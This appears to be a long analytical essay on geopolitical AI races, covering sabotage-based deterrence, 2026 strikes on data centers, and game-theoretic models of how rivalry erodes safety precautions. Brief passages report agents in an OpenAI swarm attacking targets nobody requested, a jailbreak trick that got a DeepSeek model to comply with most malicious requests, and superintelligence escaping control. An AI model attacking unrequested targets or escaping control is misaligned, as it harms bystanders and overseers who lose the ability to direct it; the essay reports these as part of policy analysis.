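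This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's emphasis on escalating in steps, but only if there is enough time. A builder that expects to finish before the rival can use missiles faces only the first two attacks, and still expects to gain 22.5 by going ahead. The example also assumes that each attack's chance of working doesn't depend on the others, but a project secure enough to survive one attack might be better prepared for the next.

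### Can a rival see it coming?

A state can't stop a project it doesn't know about. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons states might fail to follow each other's progress.

Satellites and trade records can reveal chips and data centers, but better algorithms are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. Progress may also be too fast for spies to report in time, and it may happen in many labs at once, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because a spy sent to measure a rival's progress could also steal the secrets needed to catch up.

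In the example above, suppose the rival detects the project in time with probability d. Deterrence then requires d × s, the chance of both finding and stopping the project, to exceed one half. A rival with a 70 percent chance of each has only a 49 percent chance of both, so no threat the rival would carry out can deter the builder.

False alarms are dangerous too. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a sprint to superintelligence. If s is 80 percent and x is 30 percent, the rival does better by attacking whenever it sees more than a 37.5 percent chance that the project is real, so it might attack even when it thinks the project is probably harmless.

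False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that may be attacked anyway gains less by holding back. Suppose the rival detects 90 percent of real projects and stops 80 percent of those it attacks. The loss from war needed to deter a builder then rises from about 31 if the rival never attacks a state that isn't building to 40 if it attacks such a state 20 percent of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. Their first answer works if states would attack each other's projects even without MAIM, since agreed rules and inspections could then prevent mistakes. But Delaney's figures imply a 58 percent chance that China either doesn't expect to lose its power or doesn't act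 effectively. If nobody would attack without MAIM, encouraging governments to prepare for sabotage creates a risk of false alarms that they would not otherwise face.

### Where is the line?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear threshold for retaliation because everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no such threshold, because a developer could add computing power and automate research so gradually that no single step would seem worth a war.

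Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the start of an intelligence recursion. If a huge number of AI systems are designing the next generation on their own, they write, disruption "would clearly be warranted". David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion could be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in that case, inspections could help states enforce an earlier line with a wider safety margin.

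They add that a line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries, which Russia would probably send further if it were sure nobody would shoot.

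This is a good answer to the claim that deterrence needs an exact line. But a recursion is still harder to judge than a power cut because, as Delaney points out, AI can take over research gradually. A rival would have to decide how little human involvement counts as none, probably without seeing inside the lab. Delaney suggests that small acts of sabotage could communicate where the line is, as do Hendrycks and Khoja. That might work if the builder recognizes the sabotage as a message, but a builder that blames a technical fault or a criminal gang may repair the damage and continue.

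### Hiding and hardening

A builder can try to make sabotage fail. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground data centers, training spread across many sites, and rebuilding after an attack. Each of these lowers s, and concealment also lowers d.

Hendrycks and Khoja's answer, which is mainly about the near term, is that protecting a frontier project against cyberattacks, missiles and supply cuts would take so much time and money that the builder might fall behind. Delaney adds that an attacker could plant malicious code, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the builder unable to trust its AI with military tasks.

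If a state hardens its project against sabotage anyway and refuses to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat that as confirming hostile intentions. But a company has ordinary reasons to protect valuable models from thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could help terrorists carry out cyberattacks or make viruses. Keeping a lab's security weak enough for a foreign government to sabotage it may also make it easier for others to steal its models.

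The reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a model could count as a MAIM attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft may carry less risk of war than a missile strike. But it wouldn't prevent loss of control, since two countries would then have a system that might escape.

### Who deters whom?

The builder can also threaten the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, x is above 100s in the example, so the rival won't attack and the builder goes ahead.

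Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the builder is the aggressor. In their view, a bid for total dominance is an act of war, and sabotage is a proportionate defense against it. They expect diplomatic norms to change as governments come to understand the danger, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

They also say MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, because the project stops either way. Sabotage can prevent a project this way, but deterrence is harder if the attacker stays hidden. An untraceable attack carries little risk of war, which lowers x and leaves the builder with less to lose by trying.

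In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would make losing the race less disastrous, which would give a state less reason to attack but also make its threats less credible. If losing the race would reduce the rival's payoff by only 40, sabotage would need more than a 71 percent chance of success to deter a builder that still expected to gain 100. A country that relies on threats of sabotage may therefore weaken them by investing in resilience.

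### Root's model of mutual sabotage

In MAIM, states threaten sabotage so that they won't have to carry it out. But in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma that opens Root's June 2026 RAND model, the United States and China sabotage each other in equilibrium.

Root finds that repeated play makes competition and instability worse, as do preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that result from AI breakthroughs. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated play helped.

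A separate example shows how a breakthrough can undo the benefits of repetition. Suppose two countries each get 3 in a round if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage. A country that sabotages alone gets 4. After each round, there is a 90 percent chance of another, and once either country sabotages, both do so in every later round. Always holding back is worth 30 on average, while sabotaging first is worth 13 (4 now and 9 later), so both hold back.

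Attacking first might also give a country some chance of a breakthrough worth 100, which would end the game before its rival could punish it. If that chance is above about 19 percent, attacking first is worth more than 30 and restraint breaks down. Repetition therefore protects an agreement only while the players expect to meet again on similar terms.

Root's last version adds dangers that build up over time, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation to stop the technology from spreading.

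### Data centers as targets

Wildeford and Delaney described missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable, but several countries attacked data centers in 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Fars News Agency, however, said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and was meant to identify the center's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that the Iranian attacks were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a conflict. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data center in Tehran the same month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New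 War Frontier*.

In October, Ukraine struck three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, which housed all three of the company's working supercomputers. It then hit a Sberbank site where Russia planned to install its largest supercomputer in 2027. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL, described the attacks as apparently aimed at Russian AI, though Ukraine called them a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Neither company has said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers.

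These attacks support the claim that data centers are vulnerable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin explains that data centers are large, immobile and expensive to replace. Yandex's supercomputers used American chips that sanctions make hard for Russia to buy again. But Martin expects little effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already far behind.

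The evidence on lasting damage is mixed. Amazon said in September that it could not recover data stored only at two of the damaged Gulf sites, but most of its customers had resumed work elsewhere. Sberbank reported no disruption. Russia's digital ministry began talks with the military about protecting data centers, so attacks may lead to better protection that makes later ones less effective.

The risk of starting a war is harder to estimate from these cases. Ukraine attacked a nuclear-armed state, but the two were already at war. The Gulf strikes weren't an attempt to stop someone from building superintelligence. A peacetime Chinese strike on an American AI project, or the reverse, would carry risks that we can't measure from either case.

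American interest in such a strike has at least become public. In August 2026, Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS considered how the United States might respond if China were about to reach AGI first. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes discussed infiltration and cyberattacks, and thought cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the Chinese news report *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (看看新闻全球眼, 2026), he also urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to assess what intelligence they would need to strike Chinese data centers. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Stokes's report is a think tank proposal, and it doesn't show that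 Washington has adopted the threat.

The reaction in China was hostile. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the news site Guancha (观察者网), reported criticism of the plan as extremely reckless because it cited a technology that doesn't yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. We can't tell from one news report what Chinese leaders believe. But if they also regard AGI as hypothetical, they have little reason to sabotage an American project, and they would probably see an American strike on a Chinese one as unprovoked.

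## When it matters who wins

A state that can't stop a rival's project may still find the result acceptable if the rival keeps control of its superintelligence and uses it decently. How hard a state should compete therefore depends partly on whether it expects its rival to do both.

A rival can be a worse winner because it is more likely to lose control of its system, or because it would keep control and use the system in ways the other player dislikes. A rival may be worse in only one of these ways. A cautious dictatorship might be less likely to lose control of a superintelligence than a well-meaning democracy that built one in a hurry, but the dictatorship might use its system to run a police state.

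Amodei's September essay combines the two in one sentence, which Bauschard quotes. Amodei writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that any that escaped those dangers could still dominate democracies militarily. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. A commenter in the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* would first ask whether a country's labs are likely to produce an aligned superintelligence, and only then what its leaders would do with one.

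It helps to separate disagreements about who is more likely to lose control from differences in values, because evidence can settle only the disagreements about control. If A and B each believe the other is twice as likely to lose control, at least one of them is wrong, and tests or inspections might show which. But both can be right if each simply prefers to live under its own values.

### Why this is neither zero-sum nor deterrence

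Suppose a player values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1 and its rival's safe win at v. The player's hostility, e, is then 1 − v. Roussel and colleagues use a similar quantity, the "winner's advantage", which also accounts for how much of the benefit reaches the loser and how quickly a win becomes military strength.

If both players set v at 0.7, a safe win by either one is worth a combined 1.7 to them, and a disaster is worth 0. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and each player wants the other to be careful. Suppose B is going to build a superintelligence and has a 20 percent chance of losing control. If A gives B a technique that cuts this to 10 percent, the value to A of letting B build rises from 0.56 to 0.63. In a zero-sum contest, A would lose as much as B gained from the technique.

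Some officials talk as if v were close to 0. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Bessent said in a September speech that Elgan quotes. Someone who means that literally gains nothing from making China's AI safer, because to them a safe Chinese win would be as bad as a disaster.

This game also doesn't require deterrence, since A may hold back simply because it expects B's victory to turn out well enough. B can encourage this by lowering its own risk of an accident or by credibly promising to share the benefits. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state holds back because its rivals would otherwise sabotage its data centers.

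### Whether to enter the race

The following calculation uses invented numbers and does not come from the works cited here. In it, B is certain to build a superintelligence, and A has to decide whether to compete. A's chance of losing control of its system is 10 percent, and B's is 20 percent. A values a safe win by B at 0.7.

If A stays out, it expects 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If it enters, each side has an even chance of finishing first, but competition makes both hurry and adds d to each one's risk. With d at 5 percentage points, the risks become 15 and 25 percent, and entering is worth

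0.5 × 0.85 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6875

A should therefore enter. It would break even if d were 20 points. More generally, if a is A's own risk and b is B's, the break-even value is

d* = ((1 − a) − v(1 − b)) / (1 + v)

| What A believes | v | A's risk | B's risk | Value of staying out | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is safer and has better values | 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 0.56 | 20 points |
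| A is safer and has slightly better values | 0.95 | 10% | 20% | 0.76 | 7 points |
| A is only safer | 1 | 10% | 20% | 0.80 | 5 points |
| A only has better values | 0.7 | 20% | 20% | 0.56 | 14 points |
| B's win would be as bad as a disaster | 0 | 10% | 20% | 0 | 90 points |

In the first row, A would enter for an even chance of winning unless its entry raised the overall chance of disaster from 20 percent to more than 35 percent. In the second row, it would accept an increase to only about 22 percent.

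People on neither side may see it differently. The person who started the discussion about American and Chinese AGI is a citizen of neither country and asks why a win by one would be better than a win by the other. Someone who would be equally happy with a safe win by either side should want A to enter only if d is below 5 points, even though A may find entering worthwhile when d is 19 points.

The result also depends on A's chance of winning. If that chance is one in five instead of one in two, the break-even value in the first row falls from 20 points to about 9. A weak competitor is unlikely to change who wins, but it may still make the leader hurry.

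### When each side thinks it is the better winner

B may reason the same way about A. In the online discussion *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, one writer thinks China increasingly sees itself as a "wise elder" restraining a reckless America. This is one person's impression and weak evidence of Chinese policy, but a Chinese official who held that view could use the calculation above to justify racing.

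Suppose each side puts its own risk at 10 percent and its rival's at 20 percent, and values a safe win by its rival at 0.7. Competition adds 5 percentage points to both risks. Each side's expected payoff is then 0.9 if it builds alone, 0.6875 if both race and 0.56 if only its rival builds. The type of game depends on how much the two sides value a world in which nobody builds.

| Payoff | The player's situation | If nobody building is worth 0.75 | If nobody building is worth 0.95 |
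|---|---|---|---|
| R | Neither builds | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| T | It builds alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P | Both build | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| S | Only the rival builds | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| | Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

In the stag hunt, each side should hold back only if it is at least 72 percent sure that the other will too. If a world without superintelligence were worth less than 0.6875, the game would be a deadlock, because both sides would rather race than see nobody build.

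Someone who expects a pause to lead to a much safer superintelligence later might reasonably choose a value of 0.95, while someone who expects it only to delay medical progress by decades would choose a lower one. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, considers delay a serious harm.

The two sides can't both be right about the risks. Suppose each actually has a 20 percent chance of losing control. Each thinks a joint race is no more dangerous than letting the other build alone, since the average of 15 and 25 percent is 20. In fact, the joint race raises the danger to 25 percent.

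Correcting this mistake would help but might not be enough. If both learned that their own risk was 20 percent, building alone would be worth 0.8 instead of 0.9. That is still more than 0.75, so the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma. If they learned it was 30 percent, building alone would be worth 0.7 and the game would become a stag hunt.

### When they agree who is better

Now suppose both sides agree that A is safer, and both value a safe win by A at 1 and a safe win by B at 0.7. Each outcome is then worth the same to both, so their interests don't conflict. The outcome is worth 0.9 if only A builds, 0.6875 if both race and 0.56 if only B builds. B should therefore stand aside or help A, as OpenAI once promised to do for a safer project that was close to success. If a world where nobody builds is worth 0.95, both prefer that.

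Agreeing only about safety leaves more room for conflict. Suppose B admits that it is more likely to lose control but still values its own safe win at 1 and A's at 0.7. Standing aside is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to B, while entering with d at 5 points is worth 0.6725, so B enters even though it knows this makes disaster more likely. B would stand aside if it valued A's safe win at more than about 0.79.

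Two developers with similar aims could avoid a race by finding out which of them is safer, but two governments that dislike each other's values might race even after agreeing on which of them was safer.

### The case for democratic leadership

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), partly because of how China would use AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits how far they can go. Powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to the facial recognition and biometric data that China's security agencies already use in Xinjiang, and to military work with AI-coordinated drone swarms.

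Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, put the positive side of this argument to a US House committee. He said that AI systems "are a reflection of the societies that build them" and that AI built in democracies would therefore be better for all of humanity.

The rest of Anthropic's case is about safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. When testers at a US government center used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Chinese labs also often release models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

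These figures are better evidence about misuse, where a model does what a criminal user wants, than about loss of control, where a superintelligence escapes against everyone's wishes. A lab that neglects misuse may well neglect loss of control too, but the test results don't measure that directly.

Anthropic warns that in a close race, labs would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It wants tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models, and thinks these could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

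In the entry example, such a lead would raise A's chance of winning and lower d. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning and competition added only 2 percentage points of risk, entering would be worth about 0.85 instead of 0.6875. This argument is stronger than the bare claim that the better side should race, but it depends on the leader using some of its lead to improve safety and on the rival not responding dangerously to falling behind.

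"Better us than them" is a good reason to race only if our values are better, we would still hold them after winning, and we would keep control of what we built. It must also be true that the rival would race whatever we did, and that our racing would add little risk.

### Whose values are better, and by how much

*China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026), by a writer from a country allied to the United States, accepts that China uses AI in repressive ways but argues that the United States uses it to hack foreign governments, support illegal wars and strengthen its military. The essay also doubts that the United States would share the wealth from superintelligence fairly, since it shares its present wealth so unequally. The writer would still slightly prefer the United States to have a controlled superintelligence, but cites a Gallup poll in which both countries had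 negative net approval worldwide.

One commenter in the earlier discussion expects the CCP to distribute the gains more equally than the United States would. Another replies that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters would have several chances to change course before anyone settled the long-term future. Some of the strongest arguments for the United States are therefore about its ability to correct mistakes, and don't require its present leaders to be wiser or kinder than China's.

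In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky expects people to be overconfident about which countries, companies or people are the good guys. He also notes that speeding up one's own side tends to be lucrative and exciting, while caution is neither. Anthropic would profit from the American lead it recommends, which doesn't make its ranking wrong but is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

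Scott Alexander questions how much it would matter who wins. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he imagines a superintelligence that stays aligned and produces such abundance that nobody needs to fight over how to divide it. He argues that China put Uyghurs in camps because it feared a revolt, and that a ruler with such an AI would have no revolt to fear. He thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all be decent enough to let people enjoy the results, and that the choice among them isn't important enough to justify a lower chance of human survival.

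In terms of the example, Alexander says v is close to 1 unless the winner is a sadist, an exception he admits is "doing a lot of work". But rulers repress people for reasons other than fear of revolt, including religion, ideology and a dislike of disorder. A ruler nobody could remove would also never have to correct a mistake. Such a future might be comfortable for most people and still fall far short of what a freer society could achieve.

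Even if v were exactly 1, the safer builder could still have a reason to enter, as the third row of the entry table shows. Alexander accepts this. If some developers learned how to align a superintelligence, he would want them to build one before developers who hadn't, although he would prefer that everyone use their solution.

A builder can also raise v for its rivals by aiming its AI at goals they share. *Aligned to whom?*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one such goal, "coherent extrapolated volition", which would direct a superintelligence toward what all living people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. If rivals believed that every builder would pursue this goal, the winner's identity would matter much less. But Yudkowsky and Soares consider the question a distraction for now,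 because they don't think anyone can give a superintelligence any chosen goal.

### Whether those values would survive victory

A country's values help only if its leaders still follow them after it wins. As Katzke and Futerman warned, the few people who control a superintelligence could use it against their own democracy. A commenter on the 2026 essay calls it naive to assume that American leaders, who had to seek power to reach office, would not use such a system to stay in power.

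The usual reply is that the United States has more protection against this than China does, through elections, independent courts, a free press and many private watchdogs. These institutions work partly because a president needs the cooperation of officials, soldiers and taxpayers, who can refuse. Anthropic's argument about human enforcers applies here too, since an AI that could replace a dictator's police could also replace an elected leader's.

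The 2026 essay predicts that the US government will take over the leading labs as they approach superintelligence, much as it would if private firms were about to build the first nuclear bomb. Even if a careful company built the system, its values might then have little influence on how the government used it.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a small group would seize A's superintelligence, and that A's citizens would consider that outcome no better than a safe win by B. A safe win by A would then be worth 0.85 to them instead of 1. With the other figures from the first row unchanged, the break-even value of d would fall from 20 points to 13.

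### Whether the winner would keep control

In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the whole ranking. They argue that current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that developers can't learn by trial and error when the first serious failure would be fatal. An AI's preferences, they write, "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". If they are right, Clark's claim that AI reflects the society that builds it would not hold in the most important case, AI whose first serious failure would be fatal.

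Their view would make the identity of the winner almost irrelevant. Suppose both sides had a 99 percent chance of losing control, and competition didn't raise it. If its rival built, A would expect 0.0085 from entering and 0.007 from staying out, a difference too small to matter when a world where nobody builds is worth 0.75. A player who believed this should hold back if it saw even a 0.2 percent chance that its rival would too.

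Few developers accept odds that bad, but some give worrying estimates. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who sees more than a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is doing its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, whose estimates of the danger from alignment problems ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent.

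Amodei's essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that similar but less serious incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the same systems will remain obedient tools of the Chinese state.

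The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei's sentence about China mentions the alignment risk first, then military domination as what might happen if China avoids that risk. Bauschard's question about the American side is harder to answer: why should we assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances?

It is also uncertain which country would be more careful. The 2026 essay grants that American labs put more effort into safety, but argues that the CCP's fear of losing power could make it quicker to stop a rogue AI. China's government is already closely involved in its AI companies and wants to prevent anyone or anything from challenging it. But a Chinese employee who saw a problem would have to report it privately to the party and hope someone listened, while an American could also go to the press.

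In the example, an advantage in values can make up for a large disadvantage in safety. When d is 5 points, entering the race remains worthwhile for A until its own risk reaches about 36 percent, even though B's is only 20 percent. An official who considers China's values much worse might therefore choose to race even after learning that American AI was more dangerous than Chinese AI.

### Whether the rival would race anyway

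The entry calculation assumed that B would build a superintelligence whatever A did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt this is true of China, which they say does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, because of industry constraints and government policy.

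Suppose B would certainly build if A did, but might not if A stayed out. Suppose also that a world in which nobody builds is worth 0.75. Staying out is then worth 0.56 if B builds anyway and 0.75 if it doesn't, while entering is still worth 0.6875. A should enter only if it thinks there is more than a 33 percent chance that B would build anyway. If a world in which nobody builds is worth 0.95, that threshold rises to 67 percent.

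By racing ahead, the United States may also directly speed up China's progress. The 2026 essay suggests that Chinese labs stay close to the frontier by training their models on the output of American ones, and Elgan says that China quickly adopts American advances through copying, open models and theft. Anthropic agrees that the copying is important, but concludes that the United States should stop it rather than slow down.

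Policymakers may rarely face a choice between an American superintelligence and a Chinese one. One commenter thinks they more often affect how far behind China is, for example by turning a lag of three to six months into one of six to 12. Racing then gains them a few more months of lead, which may be worth much less than the difference between winning and losing.

The success of a race should also be judged against what the United States could have achieved by other means, including an agreement, rather than by whether it ends up ahead of China. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that a race can leave the United States stronger than China but worse off than if it had never started the race.

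### How much danger entry adds

The remaining premise is that d is small, but one experiment gives some reason to think competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants became more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, even at considerable risk to themselves. Their choices also depended on whether they were ahead or behind. These results come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, so we can't use them to estimate d for a real lab. But they do suggest that an entrant should consider how entering affects its rival's safety as well as its own.

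In an early model of the race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that how much care each side gives up depends partly on how much the sides dislike each other and how closely matched they are. If a builder enters the race because it thinks its rival would be a terrible winner, that belief may also increase the d it faces.

War could also add to d. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could push states to automate nuclear decisions and leave them unsure how strong their rivals were. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

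This complicates Anthropic's plan, because a long lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners but might also give China a stronger reason to attack before the lead became permanent. If a 12-month lead lowered the added risk of an accident from 5 points to 2 but added 4 points of risk from war, the total added risk would rise from 5 points to 6. Entering the race could still be worthwhile because A would be more likely to win.

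A builder has some control over d, because it can enter without racing as fast as possible. In a later essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander grants that the more important AI is, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. But he thinks safety work would affect the race so little that we can't be sure whether it would help or hurt America's chances. If he is right, a builder that enters because it would be the safer winner has little reason to give up the precautions that make it safer.

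## How hostility, closeness and information affect precautions

A builder that enters the race still has to decide how careful to be. If precautions take time, each one lowers the builder's chance of winning. The entry calculation above took d, the danger that competition adds, as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead works out how much care competitors would choose.

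### When care costs speed

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the level of hostility between teams.

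The number m measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If m is 5, dropping them will seldom change who wins, but if m is 0.5, the weakest team can beat a careful strongest team by doing so.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Then all the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

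Now let one team cut its safety level by a small amount, x.

- Its chance of winning rises by x/m. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the benefit is the difference, es, multiplied by x/m.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to be safe. The cost is x/n.

Teams keep cutting until the benefit no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when es/m = 1/n, or

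s = m/(en)

If m is at least en, the teams take every precaution and s is 1.

If m is 0.5 and two teams consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1), then s is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. If hostility, e, is 0.5 instead, the risk falls to 50 percent. With five teams and e still at 0.5, the risk is 80 percent. Below the cap, halving hostility reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

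### Why knowing more can make things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know every team's capability. The table gives the risk of disaster calculated from their formulas, with m set to 0.5.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
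| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 72% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by being careless, since its safety level matters only if it wins. Stronger teams then have to cut their precautions to stay ahead of it. With two teams and e equal to 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. The strongest possible team, with a capability of 0.5, chooses 0.25, the level every team would choose if none knew its capability. Weaker teams choose less. The winner's capability averages one third, so its safety level averages one sixth and the risk is 83 percent.

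When both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them determines how careful the leader can be. A laggard that is g behind can overtake a leader with safety level s only by lowering its own safety level below s − g. Winning that way is worth at most s − g to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard gives up if s is no higher than g/e, so the leader sets s to g/e, or to 1 if g/e is higher than 1. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a 70 percent risk of disaster, and one that is only 0.05 ahead has a 95 percent risk. The average gap is one sixth, so the average risk is again 83 percent.

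The row for e = 0.2 matches the earlier stag hunt example, in which winning was worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9. On that scale, losing is a fifth of the way from winning to disaster. Two teams with these payoffs would take every precaution if they knew nothing about capabilities, but the risk of disaster is 72 percent if each learns its own capability. The weakest possible team has almost no chance of winning, so it gives up almost nothing by dropping its precautions, and each slightly stronger team has to respond to the one below it.

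### What changes when luck matters

That chain reaction depends on the highest scorer always winning. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a higher score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 5, and 88 percent of the time at 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

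Emery-Xu and colleagues found that risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is then more likely to change the result. They confirmed that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with two states and hostility at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness exceeds about 6. At that level, a state with a 0.1 lead in score wins 65 percent of the time.

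When states can see how far along each other are, they feel less pressure to cut corners on safety if they are far apart and more if they are close. If luck plays a large part in who wins, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so this knowledge does more to reduce the pressure.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The case supports the argument for credible disclosure, but it fits the model loosely because American officials had a false belief about their rival, whereas states in the model are merely uncertain.

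The atomic bomb better illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results on fission. Once they could forecast how long the work would take, spending rose and secrecy tightened. An AI race might likewise become more decisive as developers learn which methods work. Public test scores would then be reassuring early in the race but dangerous near the end, at least if they reflected what companies had built and not only what they had released.

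### Is a close race always more dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues found that, with public knowledge, the danger is greatest when teams are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states choose when to deploy a technology as they learn more about it, and finds that the effect of closeness depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles on the technology while it is still behind. The risk then falls when it catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

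Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players moved forward 1.5 steps for an unsafe choice and one step for a safe choice. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, those behind chose unsafe development more often than those ahead.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt the exact calculations in these models. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent didn't significantly change how often people chose unsafe development, and their general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. But each player's risk fell only on that player, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a disaster that harmed both.

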